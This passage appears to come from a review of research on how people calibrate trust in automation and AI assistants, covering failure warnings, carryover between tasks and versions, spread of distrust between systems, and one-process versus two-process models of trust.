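There is some evidence that describing failures in advance makes people trust a system less from the start, and a manufacturer might object that some people would then never use it. The cruise-control drivers who had read about too many problems started with lower trust. Jieun Lee's thesis also cites a study in which drivers who had received an explanation of a system's limits trusted it less at first, and another in which a detailed description led to excessive trust. The content of the descriptions may explain the conflict, since a long description can be mostly about what a system does well.

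Accurate warnings had little visible effect on trust in the other experiments. In the second study by Kraus and colleagues, people who had received the explanation and practised the safe stop rated their trust at 5.19 before the main drive, compared with 5.33 for the others (*p* = .63). With 47 people, the study was too small to rule out a drop of up to about 0.7 points, which is larger than the drop after the unexplained malfunction. In the experiment by Abe and colleagues, 14 of 28 drivers in each group said they trusted the car after reading the instructions.

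These experiments are much weaker evidence about whether warnings deter people from using a system. Participants used the automation because the researchers asked them to. The cruise-control drivers who were given too many warnings gained trust by driving with the system three times. Outside a laboratory, some of them might have left it switched off and kept their low opinion of it.

A specific warning can also make people more willing to use a system. In the fog example, suppose a cautious driver will use the automation only if it works on at least 97% of trips. If this driver knows only the overall figure of 95%, they will never use it. If they know that it works on 99% of clear trips and 60% of foggy ones, they can use it on the nine trips in ten that are clear and drive themselves in fog. A bolder driver who accepts anything above 90% and knows only the overall figure would use it on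 every trip. The warning would lead this driver to stop using it in fog, where its success rate is below their threshold, and keep using it on clear trips.

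## Does experience with one task or system carry over to the next?

What people learn from using a system shapes their initial trust when the task or system changes. Someone who has corrected essays with an AI assistant for a year will have expectations when they first ask it to plan a trip, when its maker replaces it with a new version, and when they try a competitor's assistant. How useful their experience is depends on the case. The same assistant may be better or worse at planning trips than at correcting essays. A new version can still correct essays, but perhaps not in the same way. A competitor's assistant may have little in common with the old one beyond being an AI assistant.

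### The same assistant on a new task

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* directly measured carryover between tasks. Participants did the grammar, travel and picture tasks in varying order, so each person moved on to a new task twice. Those whose final estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher in one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher (slope 0.296, standard error 0.043). After accounting for these final estimates, the assistant's actual accuracy in the previous task did not significantly predict the starting estimate in the next (*p* = .459). People apparently carried over their opinion of the assistant, and its past accuracy mattered only through its effect on that opinion.

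Much of this link could come from stable differences between people. Someone who answers 75% to every question about an AI will show a perfect match between final estimates and later priors without having learned anything. Biswas and colleagues found in their reanalysis that most estimates stayed the same after feedback. When the original study compared each person only with themselves, which removes these stable differences, the slope fell to 0.041 and was not significantly different from zero (*p* = .414).

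That figure is probably too low. The comparison tests whether people whose final estimate rose from the first task to the second also gave a higher prior for the third task than for the second. But someone who happens to give a high prior for the second task will tend to finish that task with a high estimate, and their prior for the third task is then likely to be lower than their prior for the second. This lowers the slope even if people do carry their opinions over.

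The assistant's accuracy is better evidence because it depended on the order of the tasks and not on how people tend to answer, so stable differences between people cannot explain its effect. When the analysis leaves out people's final estimates, each extra percentage point of accuracy in the previous task predicts a prior 0.088 points higher (95% confidence interval about 0.04 to 0.13). A previous task with 90% accuracy instead of 30% would therefore raise the next prior by about 5 points, which is a modest effect.

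The tasks themselves might explain this result, because the assistant was always most accurate on picture questions and least accurate on grammar. A program that interprets photographs may impress people more than one that checks grammar, regardless of accuracy. A better design would vary which task had which accuracy across participants, while still letting each person experience all three levels.

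### How much should carry over?

The study treats a complete reset as the rational benchmark, on the grounds that the tasks are unrelated. This would be correct only if an assistant's accuracy on one task told people nothing about its accuracy on another. But some assistants are better than others overall, so one that does well at grammar is probably also above average at planning trips. If assistants vary equally on both tasks, the best prior is

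prior for new task = average for new task + ρ × (estimate for old task − average for old task)

where ρ is the correlation between the two accuracies across assistants. A slope of 0.3 is exactly right if the correlation is 0.3, and too small if it is higher. Participants could not know that the experimenters had set the three accuracies in advance, so it was reasonable for them to expect the same pattern as in real assistants.

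The correlation also limits how firmly anyone should hold the new prior. In the earlier example, assistants averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 12 points, and a newcomer's prior was worth about 10 outcomes. If the same figures hold for both tasks, a user who is certain that the assistant is 80% accurate on the old task should have a prior for the new one worth about 14 outcomes if the correlation is 0.5, and about 57 if it is 0.9. With the lower correlation, thousands of answers on the old task are worth about four on the new one. People should therefore carry over some of their opinion but be much more willing to revise it than they were on the old task.

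Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, examined how strongly people assume that performance in one subject is correlated with performance in another. They had 203 people answer sets of trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a teammate, either another person or an AI. Two thirds of them then learned the actual scores.

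People formed separate opinions of the teammate's ability in each topic, but they expected an AI's abilities to be more strongly correlated across topics than a person's. After the first round of feedback, people whose AI teammate had low overall accuracy lowered their estimates for all four topics by similar amounts, even though their estimates for mathematics and video games were already too low. After four rounds, their estimates for the different topics were still too close together.

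Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias, because the human and AI teammates had similar strengths and weaknesses. But they created that similarity by choosing, for each topic, a language model whose score matched the human teammates'. The AI teammate was a composite, so its abilities may have been less correlated across topics than a single model's. Participants' estimates may have reflected a belief that is correct for AI systems in general, even though it was wrong for this one. Their failure to correct the estimates after feedback is harder to justify, although 16 scores spread over four topics gave them little to learn from.

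### What one answer implies about others

People also have to decide, within a task, how much an answer to one question should change what they expect on the next. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people do this the "human generalization function". They collected almost 19,000 examples in which participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in fields such as law, mathematics and moral philosophy.

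For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people left their estimate unchanged, apparently because they considered the questions irrelevant to each other. A statistical model that Vafa and colleagues fitted to the data predicts that people change their estimate after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones. The survey increasingly concentrated on pairs likely to change people's minds, so the difference between these percentages is more informative than the percentages themselves.

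When people did generalise, they sometimes made inferences that would have been sensible about a person but were wrong about the model. After seeing Llama-2 correctly answer a question about the positions of players in a football match, some thought it more likely to get an almost identical question right, but it got that one wrong. Others thought the model more likely to get simple arithmetic right after it correctly answered a question about disposable income and savings, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

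Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people make such mistakes because they assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI, which they call human projection. This assumption affects what people infer from an answer as well as what they expect beforehand. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one gets 98% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right, and a weak one gets 85% and 20% right. A single answer then changes the probability that the assistant is strong from 50% to the following.

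| Answer | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 54% | 78% |
| Wrong | 12% | 27% |

A right answer to a hard question is strong evidence of ability, because weak assistants rarely answer one correctly, while a wrong answer to an easy question is strong evidence against ability. After one right answer to a hard question, the user should expect the assistant to get 95% of easy questions right.

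Expecting someone who solves a hard problem to solve easier ones works for people taking a school test, but it fails if an assistant's errors have little to do with how hard people find the questions. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests to the 2023 version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, with about the same accuracy on questions that almost everyone could answer as on questions that hardly anyone could. A user who saw it solve a very hard problem and therefore expected 95% on easy ones would have been far too optimistic.

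The 911 people who estimated ChatGPT's accuracy expected it to depend on how hard the questions are for humans, though less than a person's accuracy would. On average, they expected about 90% accuracy on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. After seeing one of its answers, they revised their estimate for another question. In the fitted model, a right answer to a hard question raised their estimate by about 13 points more than a right answer to an easy one. A wrong answer to an easy question lowered it by about 5 points more than a wrong answer to a hard one.

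The question they had to predict was always hard, so the experiment did not directly test whether success on hard questions makes people overconfident about easy ones. People may also have generalised by similarity, treating a hard question as a better guide than an easy one to another hard question. Projection explains the results for both right and wrong answers, whereas similarity could explain only those for right answers, because a wrong answer on the less similar, easy question lowered expectations more.

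People also seem to model AI on humans when they predict its choices. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

### Does more experience correct the projection?

In a further experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people decided 60 times whether to give a mathematics question to a human or an AI, then saw whether the one they chose had answered correctly. Labels showed which of two types each question was. Humans got 78% of the easier type and 23% of the harder type right, while the AI got 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the harder type. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for both types when it had a name and a humanlike manner, compared with 15% when the experimenters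 presented it as a black box (*p* = .016).

Chance could account for some of these choices. Participants saw only the results of the option they had picked, and the difference on the easier questions was only 12 points. About one in six people who tried the human and the AI 15 times each on those questions would see the AI do better. A similar share of the black-box group chose the AI for everything, so the clearest evidence of projection is the additional 19 points in the humanlike group. But a humanlike manner may also have made people trust the AI more in general, besides making them expect human strengths and weaknesses from it.

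Projection can also make people give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. All the answers were equally useless, but some were easier to see as misunderstandings of the question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more humanlike mistake than advice on baby food. Afterwards, 49% of those who had seen the more understandable mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of the others (*p* = .005). Few went on to use it, about 15 people (3.3%) in the first group and about 6 (1.3%) in the second.

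People in a newer experiment were less sensitive to the kind of error. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, which were either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Their average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 after errors on complex ones, a difference that was not significant (*p* = .161).

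This is weak evidence against projection. Two additional errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, and the experiment could not rule out an effect of that size for errors on simple diagrams. The errors also followed an orderly pattern, since the diagrams appeared from simplest to most complex or the reverse. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unusual pattern of errors if they can see what it is. Participants who had watched the tool fail on three-box diagrams and succeed on seven-box ones had little need to guess its performance from how hard the diagrams were for humans.

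Everyday users rarely get such a clear demonstration. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI as performing well on some tasks while making frequent errors on similar ones, and users cannot easily tell which are which. A success is then good evidence only about questions very close to the original one, and users may not know which questions those are. The models that Vafa and colleagues and Dreyfuss and Raux tested are old, and current ones have overcome many of those particular failures. But as long as performance remains uneven, users can still make the same reasoning mistake.

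### When a new version breaks old habits

A new version of a system usually does the same tasks as the old one, so much of the user's experience should still apply. But users learn when a system fails as well as how accurate it is on average. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied people who make decisions after seeing an AI's recommendation. They argue that the team's success depends on the person learning when the AI fails. An update can make the AI more accurate overall but introduce errors in cases where the person has learned to trust it. They call an update compatible if the new version still gets right what the old one got right.

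Suppose an AI handles 100 equally common kinds of case and gets 80 of them right. An experienced user accepts its answers on those 80 and decides the other 20 alone, with 90% accuracy. An update then raises the AI's score to 90 by fixing 15 of the old failures and introducing errors on 5 kinds it used to get right.

| | AI alone | User and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | 98% |
| New version, user keeps old habits | 90% | 93% |
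| New version, user has learned its errors | 90% | 99% |

The team performs worse with the better AI until the user has found the five new errors. A user who applied the old overall estimate of 80% to the new version would underestimate it overall but trust it too much on those five kinds of case.

Even a compatible update can reduce the team's accuracy. If the update fixes 10 of the old failures and breaks nothing, a user who keeps the old habits loses nothing. But if the user sees some of the new successes and starts to trust the AI on everything, accuracy falls from 98% to 90%. Vafa and colleagues make the same point with two imaginary models. One can only do arithmetic, and the other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users may conclude that the more capable model is good at all mathematics and give it questions they would never have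 given the arithmetic model.

Vafa and colleagues also compared eight real models, using their statistical model to predict what people would expect of each. For users willing to rely on a model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched expectations better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5 (0.569 versus 0.528 on a scale from 0 to 1). For users who require 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest of all eight. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can cause false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

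The evidence for this conclusion is thin. At the 99% threshold, the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and they came from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The scores at that threshold depend almost entirely on how sceptical people are about questions that the model gets wrong. When a model improves, it gives more right answers, which raise people's expectations for other questions, including those it still gets wrong. Some extra confidence is therefore hard to avoid. The comparison also didn't follow anyone through an update, so it cannot show how much users of one version expect from the next.

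Old experience can also keep people from discovering improvements. A user who stopped asking an assistant about travel because it invented train times will not notice when a new version stops inventing them. The same thing happens to people who abandon a system after a bad start, except that this user's low estimate of the assistant was once correct.

### Does distrust spread to other systems?

A bad experience with one system can affect people's willingness to use others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* summarises two studies of this. In one of them, *One Bad Apple* (2024), Richardson, Sachin and Schecter had people work with several algorithms on prediction tasks. After one algorithm performed poorly, people were less willing to use other, unrelated ones. The researchers traced this to a fall in what they call human-AI collective efficacy, roughly the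 belief that people and AI can do well together.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied harmful conduct instead of poor accuracy. After participants saw one AI behave harmfully in simulated tasks, they extended their distrust and moral concern to AI systems in general. People generalized less from one human's bad behavior to other humans.

It is reasonable for some distrust of one system to spread to others, for the same reason that some carryover between tasks is reasonable. For a person who has hardly used AI, the first system they try is most of their evidence about how good such systems usually are. Suppose their uncertainty about the average system's reliability is as large as the differences between systems. If the first system turns out 20 points less reliable than they expected, they should lower their expectation for the next one by about 10 points.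 Someone who already knows ten systems well should lower it by less than 2 points, because they can tell that the bad one is unusual.

Comparing experienced users with beginners could test whether the spread is reasonable. If people are learning about AI in general, experienced users should react much less to a single failure than beginners do. If they react just as strongly, they are probably treating all AI systems as one. The greater spread from AI than from humans fits either explanation, because most people have met thousands of others but used only a few AI systems.

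What the systems share also matters. Many products with different names run on the same underlying model, so an error in one may be a good reason to expect the same error in another. Harmful conduct may reveal something about a developer's standards, which would be more relevant to that developer's other products than to a competitor's. Researchers could test whether people consider these connections by telling them that the second system came from the same developer, used the same model, or had no connection with the first. If distrust spread equally in all three cases, people would be reacting to the label "AI" rather than to what they had been told about the systems.

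## Are initial and dynamic learned trust separate processes?

A user's bad experiences with one AI assistant can shape both their dynamic learned trust in that assistant and their initial learned trust in the next one. Which kind of trust those experiences belong to depends on which system a researcher asks about, so "initial" and "dynamic" may refer to two stages of one process rather than two processes. Having separate names for them doesn't settle this. *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, for example, lists dispositional, initial, ongoing and post-task trust, but describes ongoing trust as growing out of initial trust and what the driver sees during use.

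### One estimate or two memories

On the one-process view, a person keeps a single running estimate of how good a system is. Initial learned trust is the starting value, and each outcome revises it. The beta-binomial formula and the delta rule both work this way. In both, the estimate at any point is

estimate = *s* × prior + (1 − *s*) × experience

where *s* is the weight that the prior still has. It falls towards zero as outcomes accumulate.

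On the two-process view, people form or store prior information and experience differently, and each can influence a judgement independently. Someone might remember a figure from a brochure as a fact and separately have a sense of how often the system has worked. When they judge the system, they combine the two:

judgement = *w* × what they were told + (1 − *w*) × what they saw

The equations look alike, but *w* can depend on what the person is thinking of at the time and doesn't have to fall with each outcome.

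Suppose a user reads in a brochure that a system is right 90% of the time, but it is actually right 75% of the time. If the user keeps a single estimate with a prior strength of 10, it would be about 76% after 200 outcomes. If they keep two memories and *w* is 0.2, their judgement would be 78% after 200 outcomes and still 78% after 2,000. If they then reread the brochure and *w* rose to 0.5 for a while, their judgement would rise to 82.5%, although they had learned nothing new.

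If *w* fell exactly as fast as *s*, the two views would predict the same judgements, so researchers have to look for situations where the predictions differ. The table lists four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | One estimate | Two processes |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of trust before and during use | Everything that shaped the prior loses influence at the same rate | Some influences can fade while others last or grow |
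| A manipulation of prior information | It also changes trust early in use | It can change initial trust and leave trust during use unaffected |
| Effect of prior information after ample experience | None | It can last |
| Effect of prior information on how people interpret outcomes | None in the simplest version | Possible, but then the processes are not independent |

The manipulation test works in only one direction, because outcomes cannot change an opinion that a person gave before seeing them. It also has to be done early in use, because after hundreds of outcomes, both views are consistent with the manipulated prior having no effect.

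*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) mentions a survey that fits the one-process view. People's trust tended to rise with systems that were at least 70% accurate and to fall with less accurate ones. If people have a single estimate of a system's accuracy, it should rise when the system does better than they expected, so their initial estimate would be close to 70%. But 70% may instead be the accuracy at which the systems became useful.

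### Different causes before and after use

The best-known evidence for two kinds of trust comes from an experiment that Merritt and Ilgen published in 2008. They had 255 students look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage and decide when to use an automated system. The students answered the same six questions about trust before and after using it. The two sets of answers related differently to other variables, and Merritt and Ilgen concluded that the questions had measured dispositional trust before use and history-based trust after it.

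New correlates don't settle whether the processes are separate, because a single estimate of trust would also acquire them once performance had shaped it. Suppose trust before use has a correlation of 0.40 with people's propensity to trust automation and no correlation with the system's performance. Some people then use a good system and others a poor one, so their experience varies as much as their prior trust did. If prior trust and experience have equal weight, trust after use has a correlation of 0.28 with propensity and 0.71 with performance. If experience has 80% of the weight, the correlations are 0.10 and 0.97. The estimate is the same one throughout, although someone who saw only these figures might think that the trust questions had begun to measure something else.

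*Trusting Robocop* cites a finding that dispositional trust and extraversion are related to trust in automation mainly early in the interaction. The same calculation could explain this finding.

Miller and colleagues measured 28 participants' trust in the household robot three times, first after a short demonstration and then after each of the robot's two approaches. After the demonstration, the participants also answered questions about their propensity to trust automation, their attitude to robots and how anxious they felt. Average trust rose from 5.10 out of 7 to 5.34 and then 5.54. The table shows how closely these ratings were related to the participants' other answers.

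| Correlation of trust with | Before the approaches | After the first | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust automation | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Anxiety | −0.59 | −0.36 | −0.31 |
| Negative attitude to robots | −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.57 |

Miller and colleagues suggest that people rely at first on their feelings and general dispositions, and later more on evidence about the particular robot. Negative attitudes may keep their influence because they are partly reasoned judgements, which remain relevant when people think carefully. This account resembles theories of persuasion in which people examine a message's content when they are motivated and able to think about it, and otherwise rely more on superficial signs.

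The correlations of propensity and anxiety with trust roughly halved, while the correlation for negative attitudes grew. This is a problem for the simplest one-process account. If all three characteristics affected later trust only through the starting estimate, their correlations with trust should shrink in the same proportion. People who dislike robots may have found the approach itself more unpleasant and so had a worse experience to learn from.

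With 28 people, the pattern could also be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the final correlation with propensity runs from about −0.19 to 0.53, which includes the original value of 0.42. For negative attitudes, the interval around the final correlation runs from −0.78 to −0.25, which includes the original −0.47. The robot also had no task at which it could succeed or fail, so participants learned little about its performance.

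Another analysis in the study fits the one-process view better. Propensity to trust was related to trust after the first approach mainly through initial trust, as would be expected if people started from their initial trust and revised it. The confidence interval for this indirect effect (0.01 to 0.31) barely excludes zero. People may also have given similar ratings both times because they remembered their earlier answers.

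### Does trust have a different structure after use?

If initial and dynamic trust were different attitudes, people might organise their opinions differently before and after use. Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) looked for this difference in *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*. They wrote 21 statements about a system's performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why it exists). They then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people respond to in similar ways.

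Cui and colleagues found that among 326 people who had never used a highly automated car, statements about trust formed two groups, one of which combined performance and process. They then asked 300 people about two products, a less highly automated car to measure initial trust and phone navigation to measure trust after use. The statements again formed two groups for the car, but three for navigation. Cui and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure trust with different questions before and after use.

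The comparison is not decisive, because the products differed as well as the amount of experience people had with them. Almost everyone had used phone navigation, but only about a fifth had used the car. People may have different kinds of opinion about a car that steers itself and an app that gives directions.

The third group of statements is also weak. Its eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation in answers it accounts for, was 1.06, just above the researchers' cutoff of 1 for keeping a group. In a later check with other products, the answers about process had an internal consistency of 0.62, below the researchers' standard of 0.7.

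Even a real change in structure could occur with a single process. People who know little about a product will probably answer every question from the same general impression. After using it, they may find that it works well but is hard to understand, and their answers to the two sets of questions will then differ more.

### Can one estimate explain lasting low expectations?

A lasting effect of prior information would be better evidence for two processes than a change in correlations. Morabito and colleagues found that people still rated oversold AI models higher after three tasks, but that is not much experience. Barg-Walkow and Rogers ran longer experiments. People who had read that a 75% reliable aid was only 60% reliable still underestimated its reliability after four days, whereas people who had read that it was 90% reliable gave nearly correct estimates after one day.

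Two memories would explain why a false figure has a lasting effect, but not why only the low figure has one. With a *w* of 0.2, people told 60% would settle at 72% and people told 90% at 78%, so both groups would be wrong by the same amount.

A single estimate can produce an asymmetry if people learn at different rates from successes and failures. Suppose their estimate *r* moves a fraction *a* of the way to 100% after a success and a fraction *b* of the way to 0% after a failure. If the system is right with probability *p*, the average change after one outcome is

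*p* × *a* × (1 − *r*) − (1 − *p*) × *b* × *r*

The first part is the average rise from successes and the second is the average fall from failures. The estimate stops drifting when the two are equal, which happens at

*r* = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, the estimate settles at *p*, the true reliability. If *p* is 0.75, *a* is 0.03 and *b* is 0.04, it settles at 0.0225 / 0.0325, or about 69%. For a given *p*, only the ratio of *b* to *a* affects where the estimate settles. If *p* were still 0.75 but failures had twice the learning rate of successes, it would settle at 60%.

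People's estimates approach 69% faster when the rates are larger. With these values, each outcome removes an average of 3.25% of the remaining distance. The average estimates would develop as follows:

| Outcomes seen | Told 60% | Told 75% | Told 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 20 | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| 40 | 67% | 71% | 75% |
| 100 | 69% | 69% | 70% |

After 40 outcomes, the average for the group told 90% has fallen to the true value of 75% and is still falling, while the average for the group told 60% is 8 points too low and will never reach 75%.

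Unequal rates can therefore explain why people told 60% kept underestimating the aid, but not why the estimates of people told 90% stayed close to the true figure. If one day of use lowered the second group's estimate from 90% to 75%, a second day with the same number of outcomes would lower it to 71%, and both groups would be at 69% by the fourth day, but Barg-Walkow and Rogers did not find such a fall.

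The one-process view can still explain a lasting difference if some people never revise their estimates, as was true of some participants in the AI-assistant experiment. *Learning to Trust* (2026), a study of how people interpret an AI's confidence, also distinguishes learners from non-learners.

Suppose 28% of people keep the figure they were told and the others learn at the unequal rates above. The group told 90% would then settle at an average of 75%, the group told 75% at 71%, and the group told 60% at 67%. These differences would last however long people used the aid. The 28% was chosen to fit the result for the group told 90%, but the example shows that a lasting difference between averages doesn't require two memories.

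In this example, almost nobody in the group told 90% would believe the correct figure. About a quarter would still say 90%, and most of the others would say something near 69%. Researchers could therefore test this explanation by looking at individual estimates, since group averages hide this split.

### Two learners with one starting point

The two-kernel delta rule, which fitted most of the vessel-classification data best, keeps a slow and a fast running estimate. At learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35, the starting value still has 74% of the weight in the slow estimate after ten outcomes, but only about 1% in the fast one. Early in use, the slow estimate therefore resembles initial trust and the fast one resembles dynamic trust, which may make the rule look like evidence for the two-process view.

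However, Strickland and colleagues gave both estimates the same starting value and the same outcomes. After 160 outcomes, the starting value carries less than 1% of the weight even in the slow estimate. The two estimates differ in how much weight they give to older outcomes, not in the source of their information.

A two-process version of the rule would need one component that learns from descriptions and another that learns from outcomes. The vessel experiments cannot test this, because none of them told different participants different figures for the aid's reliability. To find out whether a description has a separate influence, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the outcomes the same.

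### When prior information changes what a failure means

The simplest one-process account treats every failure alike, but drivers may treat a failure differently if they know its cause. Kraus and colleagues, for example, described one such cause, reflections, to some of their participants.

A single process can explain this, provided the person keeps more than one estimate. The driver in the earlier fog example had separate estimates for fog and clear weather, but initially based both on prior information and revised both in the same way after seeing outcomes.

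*Learning to Trust* applies a similar idea to AI systems that report how confident they are. It models each person's belief about how the AI's confidence relates to its accuracy, and feedback revises that belief. The fitted starting values imply that people initially expected the AI to be right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence, and more often when it reported higher confidence. An error at 95% confidence would therefore surprise them more than an error at 50%. Prior beliefs affect how people interpret each outcome, although the model has only one learning process.

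The model reproduced the main changes in people's behaviour in all four conditions of the experiment. This shows that a single process can produce such changes, but it doesn't rule out other processes in people. The starting beliefs, which the researchers inferred from people's later behaviour, varied a lot from person to person.

Information that arrives during use is especially hard to interpret. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. The gossip may have led people to treat the false alarms they had seen as exceptions. Or they may have combined it with their own experience into a single estimate, treating it like a report of many outcomes they hadn't seen themselves.

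### Three routes to trust

Lee and See describe analytic, analogical and affective routes to trust, which are better candidates for separate processes than initial and dynamic learned trust. Reasoning from a test result (analytic), judging a product by its category (analogical) and feeling uneasy about it (affective) are different kinds of mental activity. Lee and See also argue that feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse.

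They support the role of feelings with research on a gambling task. Healthy people began to avoid risky choices before they could identify them as risky, and their skin showed signs of an emotional response before they made such a choice. Patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes kept their reasoning abilities but did worse at the task. What people learn from outcomes can thus affect their choices before they can put it into words.

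But people in that task learned only from experience, so the results don't separate experience from prior information. Each route can operate before and during use. A driver can reason from a published test or a pattern in the failures they have seen. They can assume a car will be like a friend's, or decide after a week that it drives like a cautious beginner. They can feel uneasy because of a news report or a near miss.

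How much each route contributes probably changes with use, since people gain evidence to reason about. Lucas and colleagues describe a similar change, in which people at first assume that a machine is meant to help them, and its observed competence begins to compete with this assumption as a basis for trust as they use it. Such a change could explain why, in the robot study, anxiety became less closely related to trust.

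The order in which people come to rely on different kinds of information also depends on which kinds are available. Between people, trust often begins with predictable behaviour and only later becomes faith in the other person's motives. Lee and See report that trust in automation can develop in the reverse order. In an experiment by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started with high faith in it, and dependability and predictability became important later. Because the order seems to depend so much on what people read first, these findings suggest that trust does not develop through fixed stages.

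Still, the routes might respond to experience at different speeds. A user could correct their estimate of an aid's reliability within a day but feel uneasy about the aid for weeks. The two processes would then be separate, but this doesn't explain the lasting low expectations in the experiments by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, because the difference there was in people's estimates of reliability.

In *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (Drzakowski, 2005), 253 students searched X-ray images for guns and knives and could use an automatic screener. Both trust in the screener and feelings towards it affected how the students used and monitored it. This is some evidence that feelings have a separate influence, but not that this influence is specific to either initial or dynamic trust.

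### What people say and what they do

The phishing experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that a description may influence what people say about a system, while experience influences how they use it. Merritt and colleagues add that users may be unable to report accurately why they trust a system as much as they do. They recommend measuring implicit attitudes, which people may not be aware of, as well as asking direct questions.

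However, even if reported trust and use both depend on a single estimate, reported trust can change while use does not, as long as the estimate stays above the level at which the system is worth using. Ruling out a single estimate also requires the opposite result, a manipulation that changes use without changing the reported estimate.

In the colour-judgement experiment by Holland and colleagues, dependence on the aid changed while trust ratings stayed flat. This seems to be evidence that initial and dynamic learned trust are separate processes, but people could have produced the same result without learning anything about the aid.

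Use also depends on more than trust. Drzakowski summarises two experiments with simulated pasteurisation plants that had opposite results. In a version of the task with a small penalty for manual control, Muir and Moray found that operators who trusted the automation more spent more time using it (a correlation of 0.71). Lee and Moray found that operators used the automation more as their trust in it fell. They suggested that many operators had been running the plant by hand when the faults occurred, then tried the automation as a change of strategy. If so, people can trust a system less and use it more without having two separate opinions of it.

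### An experiment that could separate the views

Researchers could tell three groups that an aid is 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, then show all of them outcomes from an aid that is right 75% of the time. Everyone should see every outcome, even when they reject the aid's advice. Before the first outcome, the researchers would measure each person's prior and its strength, as in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*.

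The most informative step would be to withdraw the stated figure after 20 or 200 outcomes, by telling half of each group that it belonged to a different product. People who keep a single running estimate can't remove the figure because they have mixed it with the outcomes, but if they have stored the two separately, they can ignore the figure and rely on the outcomes they have seen. The table shows the predictions for a single estimate with a learning rate of 0.03 and for two memories with a *w* of 0.2.

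| | Told 60% | Told 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate, after 20 outcomes | 67% | 83% |
| The same, figure withdrawn | 67% | 83% |
| One estimate, after 200 outcomes | 75% | 75% |
| Two memories, after 20 or 200 outcomes | 72% | 78% |
| The same, figure withdrawn | 75% | 75% |

People with a single estimate might still guess that the false figure had misled them and adjust their answer. To detect such guesses, the researchers could show some participants a 65% success rate in the first 20 outcomes and others 85%. Among people told 90%, single estimates would differ by only about 9 points between the two groups, and the difference would stay the same if both groups guessed the same correction. If people could set the figure aside completely, the groups' answers would differ by the full 20 points.

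The main comparison should be between the groups, not with the true reliability, because unequal learning rates can leave all three groups below 75%. The researchers should also look at each person's estimates, because a few people who still say 60% can lower a group's average as much as a small lasting influence on everyone, and only the latter would suggest a second memory. If estimates typically vary between people by 15 points, detecting a 6-point difference between two groups with 80% probability requires about 100 people in each.

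A further comparison would test whether the source of prior information matters. Some participants would learn what to expect from a written figure and others from watching a demonstration. The researchers would then compare participants across the two groups whose estimates and prior strengths were the same before the first use. On the one-process view, these participants should respond in the same way to the same outcomes, regardless of the source.
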